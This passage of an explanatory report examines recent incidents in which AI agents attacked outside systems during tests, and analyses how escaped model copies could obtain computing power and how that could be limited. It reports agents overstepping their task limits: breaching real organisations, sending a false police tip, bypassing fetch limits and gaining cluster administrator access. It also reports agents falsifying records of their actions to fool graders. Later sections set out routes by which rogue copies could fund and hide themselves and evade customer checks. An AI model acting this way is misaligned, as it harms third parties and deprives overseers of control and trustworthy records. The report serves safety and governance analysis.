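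The agents sought access to get a better score, often for the group rather than for themselves. Some stopped working on their tasks to collect credentials and other access that might help the group. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, which makes it less likely that the agents were trying to keep themselves running. Helping the group went beyond what OpenAI had assigned, but the group was still trying to beat the same test.

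Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small tests, and the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, although the steps the agents took to set up the false entries were still visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification.

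The agents used the captured machines to run commands and extend the attack, and no account mentions an agent installing a model on them. But on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what happened there.

### Claude in hacking tests

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same external partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

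The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on 30 July. It found the fourth case, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

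Anthropic notified the affected organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

In all four cases, Claude sought access to complete the exercise. Anthropic found that it never pursued any other goal, never worked with other agents and never hid what it had done, and that it sometimes tried to stop. But according to Fortune (2026), Mythos 5 also showed what Anthropic called "motivated reasoning", because it kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, the model still attacked.

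Mythos 5 also exceeded the scope of a test by the AI Security Institute, which had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, its out-of-scope actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported the incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

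### Claude on ordinary websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported less serious cases from its evaluations and internal use of Claude. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

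Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports that Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after Claude sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects, but the police said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed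 Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Claude appears to have bypassed the restrictions to get information or complete a task, and Anthropic reports no wider aim. Outsiders would find this hard to check because Anthropic left out many details to protect the websites' owners. The false tip gave Claude no extra access or computing power, so it is better evidence of the danger of letting a model carry out invented tasks on real websites.

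### Poor containment or resource-seeking

One explanation for these incidents is that developers gave models badly designed tasks, removed safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. The Next Web wrote that the cause of Anthropic's four cases "was not a model deciding to break out". When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that its customers' models use, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, which also supports this explanation.

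The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. By his account, OpenAI did not plan the attack, but this doesn't explain what its models did.

Others see the incidents as early signs of resource-seeking. AI safety researchers have long argued that access, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them whatever its task. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

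Poor containment explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. The AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still exceeded its task in about a fifth of the runs. The records therefore support a limited form of resource-seeking, in which models take access because it might help them pass a test, but they don't show models seeking resources for purposes unrelated to their tasks. The Alibaba case comes closest to showing this because the mining had no visible link to a task, but it also has the least published evidence.

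Better evidence would have to come from outside the companies. In July, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI provided much of that detail in its August reports and gave METR more than a thousand transcripts. But METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents it was investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

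Researchers could test for a wider aim by giving the same research model solvable tasks and a chance to take more computing power than it needed. METR's investigators had no access to the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either.

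## How an AI's access to computing could be limited

An AI model needs chips to run, and every chip has an owner who can switch it off. To keep a copy of a large model running, an agent would have to rent chips, steal time on someone else's or use its developer's.

### What a copy costs to run

Suppose the model's weights take up 1 terabyte. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights need at least 13 chips (1,000 / 80 = 12.5). Cloud companies usually rent such chips in servers of eight, so in practice the copy needs two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 for the text the model is working on.

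Nvidia's H100 is a chip of this size. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for November 2026:

16 × $3.92 × 24 hours = $1,505 a day, or about $45,000 for 30 days

| How the copy rents its H100s | Price per chip per hour | Cost of 16 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| On demand, median across providers | $3.92 | $1,505 |
| Reserved in advance, median across providers | $3.26 | $1,252 |
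| On demand from Lium, a cheaper provider | $1.79 | $687 |

The money buys more than one worker, because a server can run many tasks at once with the same set of weights. But a copy on only two servers stops if the provider closes the account. To keep operating after that, the agent would need a second pair of servers, which would double the cost, or a stored copy of the weights that it could move to new servers. Moving 1 terabyte over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours.

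Chips are also scarce. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 percent of H100 listings. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a surge in demand for rental chips and a 40 percent rise in H100 prices. A copy would have to compete for chips with AI companies that have far more money.

A weaker model is much cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B, which broke into a chain of servers and copied itself in Palisade's test, takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H100, which rents for $94 a day. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fit on a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, which rents for less than $12 a day. Price and scarcity therefore limit copies of a frontier model much more than copies of a small one.

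### What a copy could earn or steal

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could support itself by working online, receiving payments in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and spending the money on inference and servers. Once its savings passed a set amount, the agent would rent another machine and copy itself there.

The paper's evidence on income is thin. It cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would rent 16 H100s for a little over three hours, or the gaming card for 17 days. If the large model instead sold access to itself at $60 a month, like the relay service Google described, it would need about 750 subscribers to cover its rent.

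How fast copies of an AI could multiply depends on how much they earn beyond the rent for their computing power. Suppose a new copy needs a month's rent, $45,000, before it can start. A copy that earns $2,000 a day saves $495 after rent and needs 91 days to pay for the next copy. At $3,000 a day it needs 30 days, and at $1,500 it never saves enough.

An agent on a stolen cloud account pays no rent. In Google's worst cases, a victim's charges for a single day were more than 66 times the $1,500 a day that this copy would cost. A victim notices losses that large quickly, but $1,500 a day might pass for ordinary use at a large company. The agent would still have to find available AI servers, which the intruder in the hijacked Amazon account struggled to do.

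### Quotas and job records at the developer

A closed model can most easily use its developer's own chips, because the weights are already there. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents could set up an "unauthorized internal deployment", a copy running on the developer's servers without approval. Running such a copy wouldn't require getting the weights past upload limits or renting chips.

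An agent may not need an ambitious goal to take computing power without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that developers reward models for being very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The same rewards might lead an agent that runs short of computing power on a difficult task to take more.

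Developers already use a program called a scheduler to assign work to chips. It can give each project a quota and record who started a job, what it runs and when it should end. Staff can then compare these records with separate measurements of how busy the chips are, and investigate any chips that are working without a matching job.

The scheduler has to enforce the quota itself, because models can break a written rule, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the danger of agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to copy themselves.

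A copy of a model running on only a few chips is hard to find even in good records. At a company with 100,000 chips, a copy using 16 would take up 0.016 percent of them, and an agent could also hide its work inside an approved job. Research agents start many jobs for legitimate reasons, so a quota tight enough to leave little room for misuse would also slow their work. In July, agents gained administrator access on one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with that access might be able to change both the quotas and the records, so the developer needs to keep a copy of the records where the cluster's administrators can't edit it.

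### Internet access for agents

An agent without internet access can't rent a server or log in to a stolen account. A developer can block all outside connections except those on an approved list. The block has to withstand attacks by the agent itself, since the agents in OpenAI's hacking test got past theirs. An approved website can also be a way out if it accepts uploads or passes messages on.

Developers can use strict blocks in tests, but customers pay for agents that browse the web, install software and manage cloud servers, which may require opening an account or renting a machine. A developer could let these agents read web pages freely but require a person's approval before they spend money, create accounts or upload large files. People who approve dozens of these requests a day may stop reading them closely. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out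 the approval step.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are, to make money laundering harder. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes similar checks for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A provider would ask for a customer's name, purpose and proof of incorporation, and look into anyone the customer sublets the chips to. It would also watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training a model when the customer said it would only run one.

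*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making such checks a legal requirement above a set amount of computing power. Providers would have to log use, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers, and regulators would audit them.

Cloud providers already have much of the information needed to limit an AI's access to computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that they collect customers' details for billing and may also measure how heavily each chip is used. But by design, they usually can't inspect the contents of a customer's work, so a server running an escaped model would look much like one running an open-weight model for a business.

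The thresholds are a bigger problem. These proposals mainly target companies that train frontier models, which takes thousands of chips. An order for 16 chips is ordinary for a start-up. A threshold low enough to cover it would force providers to check many small customers, and it still wouldn't cover a small model running on a gaming card.

Providers also differ in how carefully they check, and an agent can keep applying until one accepts it. Sarı tracks 75 providers. If each independently rejected 95 percent of false customers, an agent that applied to all 75 would still have a 98 percent chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95⁷⁵). The 2023 proposal would have providers share information about attempts to evade the checks, which would help a great deal because an applicant caught by one provider would then have trouble with the rest.

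People can also help an agent get past the checks. Someone might open an account with genuine documents and sell the login, perhaps without knowing that the buyer is an AI. Asking who owns a company can expose a shell company, but it doesn't reveal what a real person does with an account afterwards. An agent that uses a stolen account avoids the checks because the rightful owner has already passed them.

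Many legitimate customers use AI agents to rent servers, so providers can't refuse all agents. They could instead require a named person to take responsibility for each agent's account and set a spending limit. Someone could still lend their name as a front, but the police would know whom to question, and the provider could close every account under that name.

### Payment checks

A provider can also refuse suspicious payments. Card companies look for stolen cards, and banks have usually identified the people who send transfers. A program can pay in cryptocurrency without a bank account, so an agent like the one in *Self-Sovereign Agent* would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency.

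*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox as the first self-replicating program to obtain physical infrastructure through a commercial market. The program rents servers from a marketplace with Bitcoin and sets up new instances of itself on them.

EternalSeedBox rents virtual private servers, which are shares of ordinary machines. A pair of servers with 16 AI chips is a much larger purchase, so a provider has more reason to ask questions about it. Providers of AI chips could refuse cryptocurrency from new customers, or accept it only from wallets whose owners an exchange has identified. This would inconvenience some honest customers, and it would not prevent the use of stolen accounts, which already have a payment method attached.

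### Chip location checks

Some proposals would have AI chips prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key, much as it does for attestation. The round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the check can establish only a maximum distance.

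Location checks are mainly a way to find smuggled chips. They do little against an unauthorised copy of an AI on rented servers, because the chips are where they should be and the check doesn't identify the user. They would help indirectly. The operators of a data centre full of smuggled chips are unlikely to vet their customers carefully, so finding it would remove one place where a copy could run. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key might evade the check by using the key to respond from another machine in the approved area.

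### The US rule on remote access

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foreign data centres to investigate who uses their chips. It is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Before then, US export law mostly didn't cover such rentals. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the government decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

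The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

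Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of the 1-terabyte model.

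The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across connected sites. It also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. A customer might still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unconnected operators.

An unauthorised AI would usually fall outside the rule, because it has no headquarters or parent company and a copy on 16 chips would use about 2 percent of the threshold. But the rule gives data centres a reason to hire the staff and keep the records that broader checks would need. The US government had already attached similar conditions to some chip sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that made customer checks and safeguards on remote access a condition for considering exports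 of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China.

Earlier controls on the chips themselves have failed on a large scale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, that is around a million chips. Governments will find it even harder to track remote logins than to track chips.

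### METR's case that copies could spread

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, November 2024) considers how AI agents that nobody controls might earn money, obtain chips and avoid shutdown, and finds no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale.

METR looked at business email compromise as a possible source of income for AI agents. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier and trick a company into sending them money. If agents took 5 percent of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To get computing power, they could set up shell companies to get past basic customer checks, or buy gaming graphics cards in shops. To avoid a shutdown, they could spread themselves over many hidden groups of machines.

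At $1,505 a day per copy, $200 million a year would keep about 360 copies of the 1-terabyte model running on some 5,800 chips. That is an enormous amount of computing power for a criminal group, but small compared with what a leading developer uses to train one model.

The 5 percent share is the weakest part of the argument. Human criminals can use AI for the same frauds, and they also have experience, contacts and people who can withdraw cash. Banks and potential victims would adapt if such fraud grew quickly. The agents would need a steady profit, since even a small daily loss would reduce their number.

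Gaming cards suit small models better than large ones. A one-terabyte model would fill at least 32 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and the cards exchange data much more slowly than the chips in an AI server. Groups of machines could plausibly stay hidden, because 16 chips don't stand out in a large data centre. But each new copy of the model needs another account, payment or front, and each of these can expose the others.

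*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further than METR, arguing that shutting down servers becomes ineffective as a safety measure once an AI can replicate reliably. It suggests that the obstacles to replication remaining in 2025 could be overcome within a few generations of models. Even without those obstacles, closing an account would still stop the copy that depends on it. Shutdowns fail only if copies appear faster than people can find them, which depends on the AI's income and the supply of chips as well as its skill.

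### The case that copies would stay weak

Sceptics can accept that a model can copy itself and still doubt that the copies would achieve much. The copies would have little money, because honest online work pays little. They would run slowly if they had to use scattered, second-rate hardware, as Anthropic's trial with TV boxes showed. Companies with newer models and more chips would outcompete them in any open market. The copies would also fall behind, because training a better model takes far more computing power than running one.

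Vermeer (2025) writes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, that an escaped AI might have to "scrounge" for computing power on many different devices while fighting those devices' defences, whereas the people hunting it could use whole data centres.

This argument is convincing for honest work, but a copy that steals its computing power doesn't need to be efficient. LLMjackers already stay in business even though the accounts they use keep getting closed. Slow hardware is a handicap during a break-in, when defenders may respond within minutes, but it matters much less for writing fraudulent emails. The copies could also switch to a better open-weight model when one came out, although the agent program would then be running a different model.

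Even a copy that earns little money could do serious damage. Renting hardware for a day to run the 1-terabyte model costs about as much as nine median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against the AI Security Institute's hardest network, and a single copy with similar skills could do harm on that budget. The sceptical argument is therefore strong against the prospect of a large, self-supporting population of frontier models, but much weaker against that of a few copies running on stolen accounts.

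### Finding and shutting down copies after an escape

If an escaped model is running on a rented server, the provider can close the account and keep a record for investigators. But it is hard to know which account to close. To the provider, the model may look like a customer with a normal workload, and the victim of an attack may see only the last machine in a chain. Hugging Face, for example, blocked its attackers without knowing whose agents they were.

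The same problem came up in a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook an AI for a foreign state might retaliate against the wrong target.

Shutdown gets harder with every copy. Air and colleagues warn that once an agent starts replicating beyond the machines it was launched on, there is "no single off switch". Vermeer examined what the United States could do on its own at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. The study covers three kinds of action, all of them extreme:

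| Option | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power grids below | Buildings shield computers; other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack |
| Internet shutdown | Operators disable routing or the system that translates website names into addresses | Many operators are abroad; the AI could use other routes or numerical addresses |
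| AI tools | Programs compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it | The tools don't exist yet and could themselves get out of control |

Vermeer estimates that exploding 50 to 100 weapons would cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and that about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls would still cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres often have such shielding. The attack could leave the AI's computers working while destroying the power and communications that people would need to respond.

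Disabling the system that finds websites by name looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But most lookups would fail only after about a day, because other servers keep copies of the records. The shutdown would also harm people more than the AI, which doesn't need names to find a machine. Cutting the internet's physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, plus satellites and private lines. None of these measures would delete a copy of the AI that was already running.

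Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work, mainly because defenders could give them so much computing power. The tools' makers would have to trade control against effectiveness, because a tool that has to wait for permission may lose to an opponent that can act immediately.

The study assumes the worst case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers and has already spread across the world. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which would be the obvious response to a few copies on known servers. Vermeer also recommends that governments plan with other countries in advance, so that each could act quickly against the machines on its own territory.
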